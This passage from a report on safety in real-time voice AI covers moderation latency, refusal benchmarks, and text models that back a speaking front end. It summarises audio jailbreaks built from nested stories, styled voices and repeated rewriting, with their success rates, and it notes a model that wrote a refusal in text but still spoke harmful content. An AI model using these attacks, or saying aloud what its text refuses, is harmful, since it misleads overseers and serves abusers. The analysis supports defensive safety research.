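seconds of the sentence, up to its full length. In these invented examples, the sentence lasts four seconds, and checking and stopping take 0.7 seconds together:

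| How the service generates the reply | Sentence starts at | Full text available at | Harmful speech heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At playing speed | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | All 4 seconds |
| Three times as fast | 6 seconds | 3.3 seconds | None |
| Three times as fast | 0 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 2 seconds |

A check on only part of the sentence could act sooner, but it would make more mistakes. For example, it might stop the audio after "To kill" when the full phrase is "To kill the process", which is harmless advice about a computer.

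OpenAI's Realtime, Gemini Live and Nova Sonic can all generate speech faster than it plays, which gives a safety check more time to run before the user hears the audio. But some of the unplayed audio will already be on the user's device. When a user interrupts, Google and Amazon expect the developer's app to stop playback and clear the queue. A safety check would also rely on the app to do this, and an attacker who controls the app could keep the audio.

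Actions can be harder to reverse than speech. If an interruption cancels a tool call that has already had an effect, Google leaves it to the app to try to undo the effect. In OpenAI's Realtime service, truncating a reply also deletes the server's transcript of it, so that the conversation contains no text the user hasn't heard. Developers who want to use that text to investigate an incident need to save it before the app truncates the reply.

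A check on the user's request can also come late, because the Realtime service may deliver the transcript of the user's speech after the reply. Microsoft suggests using GPT Realtime Whisper, a separate live speech recogniser, for monitoring and moderation while other models process the audio. Starting the transcription earlier should help, but the check still has to wait for any words that change the meaning of the request.

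### Outside tests of refusal

*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford University and two partners, compared 14 audio models with three cascades, each combining a speech recogniser with GPT-4o. In its safety test, the systems received harmful requests as audio, and a judge model scored their text replies. GPT-4o Audio reportedly refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and the cascades between 97.8 and 98.9 per cent, while Gemini models refused far fewer.

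The comparison between GPT-4o Audio and the cascades is useful because both use a version of GPT-4o. Giving the model a written transcript instead of the recording made almost no difference, but there was almost no room for improvement. The lower Gemini results don't show the effect of internal text, because those models also differ from GPT-4o in training.

*Now You Hear Me* describes a more elaborate and much more successful attack, which hides a harmful request inside nested stories where authoritative characters pass on the instructions. The researchers gave GPT-4o Realtime the stories as text, then as synthetic speech in five styles, including authoritative, warm and urgent, and reported the result for the most successful style.

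They also tested an attack that rewrites a spoken request over 30 rounds. One version always used a standard voice, and the other kept the best-scoring style in each round. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o Realtime:

| Test set | Story as text | Story as speech, best style | Rewriting, standard voice | Rewriting, best styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 44.42% | 57.88% | 89.03% | 95.00% |
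| JailbreakBench | 40.00% | 66.67% | 87.00% | 96.33% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 43.00% | 55.00% | 84.00% | 91.00% |

Taking the best of five styles favours speech, because the best style will have done well partly by luck. If every style had the same success rate as text, random variation would raise the best of five by about 2.5 points on AdvBench's 520 requests and nearly 6 points on MaliciousInstruct's 100. Luck can't explain most of the 13-point rise on AdvBench, but it could explain around half of the rise on MaliciousInstruct. The styled version of the rewriting attack also had more chances to succeed, because it could choose between styles in every round.

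Even if a user transcript made GPT-4o Realtime refuse exactly as it does in text, the stories would still succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. Using speech rather than text raised the attack's success rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.5 to 13 points, depending on the test set, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-Omni by 6 to 14 points.

Neither of these outside tests covers GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8 Live, Google's current default for voice apps. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety on difficult requests about illicit behaviour taken from real conversations, while the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74. On synthetic requests, the scores were 0.97 and 0.63. OpenAI built these tests around cases the older models handled poorly, so the differences probably overstate the general improvement.

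These tests don't reveal what internal text contributed, because outside testers of a commercial service can't switch the text off and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the speech model or a moderation system. The origin of the reply transcript is also unclear. The model could have written the words before speaking, or a recogniser could have transcribed the speech afterwards, and the transcript would look the same. Outsiders can still transcribe the audio themselves and compare it with the text the service returned, which could show how often the two disagree in a finished product, but not why.

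### Text models behind a speaking front end

Some full-duplex systems now have a separate text model that supplies facts or instructions to the model that speaks. This gives refusal training another chance to work, because the text model receives the user's request as text. But the speaking model still has to follow the text model's output.

*Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a system of this kind from PersonaPlex. When the front end needs outside information, it generates a special token. A text model prepares an answer from the transcript that a recogniser has been making of the user's speech. The program then inserts the answer between two markers in the front end's text stream, within one 80-millisecond frame, and the front end paraphrases it in its reply. An earlier system, MoshiRAG, instead compresses the text and mixes it into the stream for the user's audio.

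Go and colleagues measured how often the text model supplied a correct answer and how often the front end then answered correctly aloud. The results below use GPT-4.1 as the text model:

| Question set | Context Spanning, text supplied | Context Spanning, spoken answer | MoshiRAG, text supplied | MoshiRAG, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 91.1% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 78.2% |
| Web Questions | 79.4% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 68.9% |
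| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.7% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 43.2% |

The gap between each pair of columns is the minimum share of questions on which the front end had the right answer in text but didn't say it. The true share could be higher, because the front end may have answered some questions correctly without help. For Context Spanning, the minimum was 7.3 per cent on TriviaQA and 12.7 per cent on Web Questions. For MoshiRAG, it was 27.6 per cent on arithmetic, so how the text is passed on matters a great deal.

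Neither system's results include refusals. A refusal could be easier to pass on than a fact because a short stock phrase is enough, but the front end may already have started its reply. In Context Spanning, the front end waits about a second on average for retrieval, and meanwhile speaks an opening that doesn't depend on the outside information. If that opening sounds cooperative, the front end has to reverse it to refuse.

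The front end also decides when to consult the text model. Let d be the chance that it does so for a harmful request, q the chance that the text model refuses, and f the chance that the front end says the refusal aloud. If the front end refuses a share u of the requests it handles alone, the overall refusal rate is roughly

R = d · q · f + (1 − d) · u

ignoring cases where the front end refuses after the text model has complied. With invented values of 0.8 for d, 0.99 for q, 0.9 for f and 0.6 for u, R is about 83 per cent. The text model refuses almost everything it receives, but the complete system answers about one harmful request in six.

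GPT-Live has a similar division of labour. OpenAI's system card states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. However, according to OpenAI's delegation guide, the backend's tool settings apply only after GPT-Live delegates, and developers use the front end's prompt to guide when it does so. OpenAI's safety scores include delegation, so they measure the combined system and can't show how often the front end relayed a refusal from the backend.

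*SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) also built its front end from PersonaPlex, but used a text model to give it instructions instead of facts. Every two seconds, this "director" model reads the front end's text and a transcript of the other speaker, then decides whether to send an instruction such as "Ask for a latte." The program inserts the instruction into the front end's text stream. Reinforcement learning taught the front end to carry out instructions without becoming unnatural or talking over the other person.

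The team used 200 conversations to test whether models could complete four goals in order. PersonaPlex without a director had the lowest completion rate. A version of SteerablePlex trained on single instructions did better than the other open models but rarely completed all four goals in order. After training on conversations with several ordered instructions, SteerablePlex overtook GPT-Realtime on both measures. Some of the test scenarios had supplied training conversations, but the advantage held on 20 scenarios that the team had kept out of training.

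These goals were ordinary conversational tasks, so the results don't show whether the front end would obey an instruction to refuse. They do suggest that a front end that follows one instruction won't necessarily follow a series of them, which matters if a user keeps pressing after the first refusal. PersonaPlex is a risky starting point because in the DUPLEX JAIL experiments it sometimes wrote a refusal and still gave a harmful spoken response. The director may also be late, because the front end can say five or six words in the two seconds between checks.

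A system can refuse without relying on the front end. In GPT-Live, OpenAI's safety system can interrupt the model and play a spoken safety message instead, but it can't take back anything the user has already heard.
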